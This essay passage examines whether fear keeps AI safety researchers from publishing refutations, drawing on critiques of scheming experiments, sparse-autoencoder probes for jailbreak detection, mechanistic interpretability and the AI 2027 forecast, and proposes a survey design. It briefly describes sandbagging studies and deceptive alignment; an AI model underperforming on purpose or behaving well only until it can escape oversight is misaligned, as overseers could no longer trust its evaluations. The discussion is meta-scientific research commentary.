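*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by twelve researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, is the broadest of the six. They compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language, and argued that both fields relied on anecdotes, ran too few control conditions, lacked a clear theory of what they were testing, and read too much intention into behavior. In one study of "sandbagging," or deliberate underperformance on a test, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. Summerfield and colleagues pointed out that this doesn't rule out the more mundane explanation that models tend to follow instructions. They reran no experiments, and they think the risk of scheming should be taken seriously.

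Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had worked on four of the papers they cited, replied in detail. He was glad they had written the critique and sympathized with most of what it said about anecdotes, controls and theory. But he thought avoiding words like "belief" would make papers harder to read for no scientific benefit. He also objected to their statement that his team had "admitted" in supplementary material that one scenario was contrived, because the team had said so prominently all along.

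Three of the critiques concern sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool. A language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers in which many concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the list using a few active components from a very large set, in the hope that each component stands for one concept. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, then tested them on unfamiliar jailbreaks, tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Simple probes trained on the original activity did better than probes trained on the autoencoder's components. According to an earlier Google DeepMind progress update, scaling up these autoencoders had been one of the team's two main goals, but the team made them a lower priority after the negative results.

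*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that probes built on autoencoders did not consistently beat simple methods. Two of its five authors had worked on the DeepMind study. The group was partly correcting itself, since *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* described the results as "substantially more negative" than those in the group's own post a few months earlier.

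Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought DeepMind had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued that even if an autoencoder separated a model's concepts perfectly, a probe restricted to a few of them might not work any better on new data. He therefore saw the experiment as a test of whether interpretability helps with this kind of task, more than as a test of autoencoders. A DeepMind researcher answered that several other attempts had failed too, and that finding good uses for such a promising tool shouldn't be so hard. Marks accepted much of this. He also regretted not having written more publicly about which uses seemed promising, "instead of leaving my thoughts in cranky google doc comments and slack messages." This is firsthand evidence that technical criticism stays private, though Marks didn't say that fear was the reason.

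Dan Hendrycks rejected mechanistic interpretability as a whole in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), written with Laura Hiscott for the online magazine AI Frontiers. He argued that neural networks, like the weather, are too complex to explain piece by piece, and listed methods that had disappointed. One was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. Hendrycks preferred to study patterns across many neurons at once, an approach his own group uses. The article's newsletter edition said DeepMind was giving less priority to mechanistic interpretability in general, which overstated the company's decision. The website version mentions only sparse autoencoders.

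The sixth critic, a blogger who writes as titotal, examined the calculations behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) objected, among other things, to the idea that the length of the tasks AI can complete might grow "superexponentially," with each doubling taking less time than the last. Such forecasts are very sensitive to small changes in their assumptions. If the first doubling took five months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the length would become infinite after 50 months (5 ÷ 0.1). If each took 5% less time, this would happen after 100 months.

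Eli Lifland replied for himself and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo. They agreed to correct a misleading graph, dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They still defended their main conclusions, though Lifland later said the changes might plausibly move their central forecast significantly.

| Critique | Employer or funder | Tie to the target | Response |
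|---|---|---|---|
| Summerfield and colleagues on scheming experiments | UK government | Some shared colleagues | Detailed and mostly friendly reply from Hubinger |
| Smith and colleagues on sparse autoencoders | Google DeepMind | Their own team's method | Marks disputed the interpretation, and LessWrong featured the post |
| Kantamneni and colleagues on sparse autoencoders | Includes Google DeepMind and MIT staff | Some authors had worked on the method | A leading machine learning conference accepted the paper |
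| Marks on DeepMind's experiment | Anthropic | Same specialty, competing company | DeepMind researchers debated it with him and agreed in part |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott on mechanistic interpretability | Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit (Hendrycks) | Same field, competing method | Many readers disagreed with a later comment in which Hendrycks made a similar case |
| titotal on AI 2027 | Not public | None known | Corrections, $500 and continued disagreement |

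### Reading the table

On a generous reading, four of the six critiques fit the prediction. Smith and colleagues criticized their own method, and so did some of Kantamneni's group. Titotal used a pseudonym. Summerfield and colleagues work for a government, so they don't depend on the field's philanthropic funders. The critiques by Marks and Hendrycks fit less well, because both used their own names to criticize people in or near their own specialty.

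Even the government researchers were not complete outsiders. They thanked Joseph Bloom for comments on their draft, and Bloom had written *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) with a large group that included staff of Apollo Research, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the scheming studies came from Apollo and Anthropic.

Whether four fits out of six support the hypothesis depends on how often critiques would fit the prediction anyway. Suppose 60% of critiques would come from untied critics, anonymous writers or the target itself even if nobody feared any social cost, and social cost raised this to 80%. The probability of exactly four fits out of six would then be 31% without social cost and 25% with it, which would be very slight evidence against the hypothesis. If Hendrycks counts as an untied critic because he runs his own organization, there are five fits, and their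 probability is 19% without social cost and 39% with it, so this one debatable label is enough to reverse the conclusion.

There is also good reason to expect targets to refute themselves, whether or not others are afraid to criticize them. A team that has worked on a method for a year has the code, the data and a salary for testing it. Summerfield and colleagues describe a case from ape research. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, set out to show that a chimp named Nim could learn sign language. He recorded every session and later saw in the videos that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. An outsider without the videos could not have discovered this. Terrace published his negative results, and funders then abandoned the whole field, which gave many of his colleagues reason to resent him.

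A pseudonym is also weak evidence of fear, because many people on these forums use one for everything they write. Titotal had already built a reputation under that name.

Choosing the cases by hand makes these problems worse, because the critiques that come to mind are the ones people read, answered and remembered. A short list of them will make the field look more responsive than it is and overrepresent the forums. One commenter on an interpretability post complained that the field's account of itself leaves out researchers in explainable AI, an older academic specialty, unless they have links to the rationalist scene. A list drawn from LessWrong would leave out those researchers' refutations too. Above all, the table omits anyone who had a doubt and stayed silent. It is impossible to tell whether untied researchers were more likely to publish without knowing how many tied and untied researchers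 noticed each flaw.

Criticism of leaders seems to fit the prediction better. In early 2023 Ozzie Gooen wrote that the recent posts complaining about EA's leadership came mostly from newcomers, people on the edge of the community or anonymous writers. He took the anonymity as a sign of discomfort. This too was only an impression, and it concerned criticism of people with power over jobs and grants. Someone refuting an experiment often has no reason to mention those people.

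### Critics who felt welcome

Some critics have found the community unusually receptive. David Thorstad, a philosopher who writes the blog Ineffective Altruism, was at an EA conference when he responded to Gooen. He said the blog had led to regular invitations to speak at EA events. Many of his readers, perhaps most, were effective altruists, and they often read his criticisms to the end. They seemed to prefer his denser posts to the lighter ones. He thought they were more open and tolerant toward critics than many other communities he belonged to, including other highly educated ones.

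Thorstad acknowledged that he had sometimes met pushback and been frightened, and that he couldn't promise he would never be punished. He didn't claim to speak for people who made other criticisms or had less secure positions. His criticism also concerned a whole movement's ideas, not a few colleagues' experiment.

An early reviewer of Gooen's post went further and told him that discomfort was not a problem. Gooen didn't try to prove otherwise, since he only wanted to explore what the problem might look like. A commenter who had often criticized parts of EA said people made this claim strikingly often. They feel free to speak and see others speaking, so they conclude that everybody feels free. A grantmaker who works mainly with people who agree with them may hear a fair amount of pushback from those people and never learn that others with more serious disagreements are keeping quiet. The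 commenter knew many people who found longtermism implausible but had decided, rationally in the commenter's view, that it wasn't smart to say so.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the commenter's point. Suppose 100 people have a criticism, and 60 of them feel safe publishing it while 40 don't. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second publish, there will be 34 published critics, 30 of whom (88%) felt safe. An observer who asked only published critics would find that 12% had felt unsafe, when the figure for everyone with a criticism was 40%.

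This reply shows that testimony like Thorstad's can't settle how common fear is, because friendly replies to critics who publish don't show how many others were too frightened to. Silence doesn't show that fear is common either, so both sides need evidence from people who had doubts and didn't publish. Gooen knew several smart people who had given him new arguments against parts of EA in person but seemed reluctant to post them. They may have been afraid, or they may have preferred to spend their time on other things.

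### Other reasons for silence

Checking someone else's work takes a lot of time. titotal apologized for the length of the AI 2027 critique, explaining that every time it seemed finished, more problems turned up. Another reader had almost found one of those problems earlier. *The practical value of flawed models* describes how its author tried out the AI 2027 code and set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because the assumption looked suspicious. The author didn't discover how strange the curve was, missed several other problems and didn't write up the doubt. Nothing in the account suggests that fear was the reason. The author had taken only a quick look, and later praised titotal's critique in public.

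If lack of time is the main obstacle, strangers should abandon their doubts about as often as friends do, paying people to check should help both groups equally, and people who give up should mostly do so before they know whether they are right. If social cost is the main obstacle, the two groups should differ, and some people should finish checking and then not publish.

Critics also gain little from refutations. If titotal's critique took 100 hours, the $500 came to $5 an hour, and most critics get no money. Researchers usually gain more by adopting a popular method than by testing whether it works. Transformer quotes a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe on why academics were taking up mechanistic interpretability: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." But critics can get credit too. Kantamneni and colleagues published their negative results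 as a conference paper, which MATS lists among its fellows' work.

Offering silent critics a choice between a signed paper and an anonymous post would help show whether fear or lack of reward keeps them silent. Critics who see no reward in refutations would want their name on the work and a line on their CV, while those who fear the reaction would give up the credit to stay anonymous.

Some claims are too vague to refute. It is much harder to test the claim that a method "helps us understand" a model than the claim that a probe detects lies 95% of the time. Smith and colleagues noted that nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare an autoencoder's components with, so they had to find a practical task at which the method could clearly fail. Summerfield and colleagues had similar trouble with scheming, because researchers had not agreed on what would count as evidence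 for it. Critics of interpretability also face disagreement about what makes research useful. Some machine learning researchers dismiss nearly all arguments about long-term benefits as too speculative to discuss.

If claims go unrefuted because they are vague, precise claims should attract refutations even from their authors' friends, and vague ones should escape refutation even when made by strangers with no influence. Titotal's case fits this explanation, since AI 2027 published both its code and its reasoning. Work published in that much detail is easier to refute, so a shortage of refutations might partly reflect a shortage of detail.

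Work in a fast-moving field can also become outdated before anyone corrects its mistakes. Titotal had already written most of a critique of the AI 2027 model when Lifland released a new version on June 8, 2025. Titotal published the critique eleven days later, and most of the objections still applied, but a slower critic might have refuted a model nobody used anymore. Summerfield and colleagues, who wanted more rigor, granted that adding every possible control could delay a study until it mattered much less.

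Researchers who lose faith in a method may stop using it without publicly criticizing it. Hendrycks once thanked Neel Nanda for publicly explaining a change of direction, and added, "Most people pivot quietly." In the same comment, he blamed the long dominance of mechanistic interpretability partly on "genius worship" of Chris Olah, a pioneer of the approach, whom he called a close friend of the inner circle. So many readers disagreed that he asked them to mark which parts they objected to. Genius worship is a social explanation for the field's loyalty to the method, but it doesn't explain why doubters would stay silent, because admirers would have had no doubts to suppress.

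Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described a further move away from reverse-engineering whole models toward work that his team could test on practical tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* then criticized the new approach, arguing that such tests reward whatever beats simpler methods, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Once the debate has shifted like this, few people are interested in a refutation of an old autoencoder experiment. Citations could help show whether researchers have moved on or are afraid to criticize. Researchers who have moved on would probably stop relying on the old result, while those who privately doubt it but fear its authors may keep citing it politely.

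Other critics may stay silent because they expect no answer. A commenter on Gooen's post thought AI safety researchers barely engaged with criticism, even from well-qualified people. The commenter said that a critical post on deceptive alignment, the idea that an AI system might behave well only until it could safely stop, had received one or two thoughtful comments at best, while posts predicting doom drew far more attention. Gooen agreed that there were obstacles besides discomfort. He said critics often misjudge how decision makers think and can waste a lot of time writing to them.

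Some targets answer at length, as Hubinger and Lifland did, but both were answering critiques that had attracted wide attention. If critics stay quiet because they expect to be ignored, little-known critics should be the quietest even when they have no ties, and a promised reply should encourage them. A critic who fears the authors might be less willing to write if the authors promised to read the whole critique.

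Finally, researchers may not publish a criticism because someone else has already made it. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one researcher mentions dropping a planned post because an earlier critique, "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability," covered similar ground. The researcher disagreed with parts of that critique, so readers missed some differences of opinion. This can explain why a flawed result has few refutations, but not why it has none, since it applies only after somebody has published one.

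A critic may face several of these obstacles at once, which makes it hard to say how much any one of them explains. Suppose 100 researchers each have a sound objection, but 70 lack the time to write it up and 40 fear the reaction. If the two problems are unrelated, 18 people have neither and publish. Removing all fear would raise the number to 30, while giving everyone enough time would raise it to 60. Removing fear would let only 12 of the 40 fearful researchers publish, because the other 28 would still be too busy. Counting the researchers who say they are afraid would therefore greatly overstate how many refutations fear had prevented.

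### What interviews with experts can add

The 17 interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety* show what some researchers will say on the record. The interviewer asked whether the AI safety community had made or was making any big mistakes. Eight people said it was too insular, four said too many members didn't think for themselves, and three said the community was too close to the leading AI companies.

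Several people made blunt criticisms under their own names. Adrià Garriga-Alonso said that the field's purely theoretical projects "did not work that well" and expected the same of the current ones. The examples included the research programs of a colleague, John Wentworth. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI thought the community's record had quite possibly been harmful for the world. Such remarks are hard to reconcile with a general fear of criticizing research agendas.

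The interviews are much less informative about refutations. It takes a minute to say that an agenda looks unpromising, and the people working on it can dismiss this as a difference in taste. The interviewer also didn't ask whether anyone was afraid to speak or had withheld criticisms. He chose people partly for their seniority and partly for how easily he could reach them, so junior researchers who depend on references and small grants were less likely to be included. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, though many of the interviewees criticized it. The counts are minimums, because the interviews didn't all cover the same subjects.

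A survey about fear would need more specific questions. "Do you feel comfortable criticizing others in AI safety?" could lead people to think of OpenAI's business decisions, which most of them can criticize freely. A better question would be, "In the past year, did you come to believe that a published result was wrong and decide not to say so publicly?" Those who answered yes could then describe their relationship to the people who produced the result, how far they had checked it, and what stopped them from speaking.

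### A study that could separate the explanations

Researchers could start by drawing 60 results at random from a year's technical safety papers and prominent forum posts, whether or not anyone had criticized them. This would avoid the main weakness of a hand-picked table. For each result, they would find ten people with the skills to check it, about half of them with ties to its authors. They could identify shared papers, employers and some funders from public records, and participants could report friendships in confidence.

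They would then ask each person five things: whether they had read the result, doubted its main claim, checked the doubt, told anyone and published it. The answers would show at which step doubts are dropped. If tied readers noticed fewer flaws than untied ones, trust or shared beliefs would be the likely reason. If both groups noticed and checked flaws equally often but tied readers published less, social cost would become a more plausible explanation, although friends might also have settled the matter by email. Independent experts should check a random sample of the unpublished doubts, because a missing refutation is a loss only if it would have been correct.

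An experiment could test what would get people to publish their doubts. Researchers would randomly offer some people with unpublished doubts a way to publish anonymously, through an editor who checked their evidence, and offer the others nothing. If social cost is the obstacle, the offer should help critics with ties to the people they would criticize much more than it helps strangers. If credit matters more, few critics of either kind would want the offer.

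The field's size limits what such an experiment could find. Sixty results with ten potential readers each give 600 pairs of reader and result. If half of those people have read the result and 30% of these doubt it, there are 90 doubts, or 45 in each group. The experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of doubts published from 20% to about 48%, but it could easily miss a smaller effect. Comparing tied with untied critics would require more doubts, perhaps from several years of results. Testing paid time and promised replies as well would make the groups even smaller.

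Hypothetical cases could cover the remaining explanations more cheaply. If 150 researchers each judged eight imaginary situations, there would be 1,200 answers. Each case would describe a flawed result and randomly vary its details:

- whether its author is a friend, a stranger or someone who advises the critic's funder
- whether checking would take two days or two months
- whether the claim is precise or vague
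- whether people still use the method
- whether the refutation would count as a paper
- whether the author usually answers critics

The participants would say how likely they were to publish, and the researchers could estimate how much each detail changed the answer. People probably overestimate their own courage, so the answers would be more useful for ranking the obstacles than for estimating how many refutations are missing. The researchers could check the answers against the real doubts. If friendship made little difference in the imaginary cases but a large difference among actual critics, people would be underestimating its effect on them.

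A university team with no grants from the field's main funders should run the study and keep the answers, because a researcher who fears a grantmaker is unlikely to say so in a study that the grantmaker funded.
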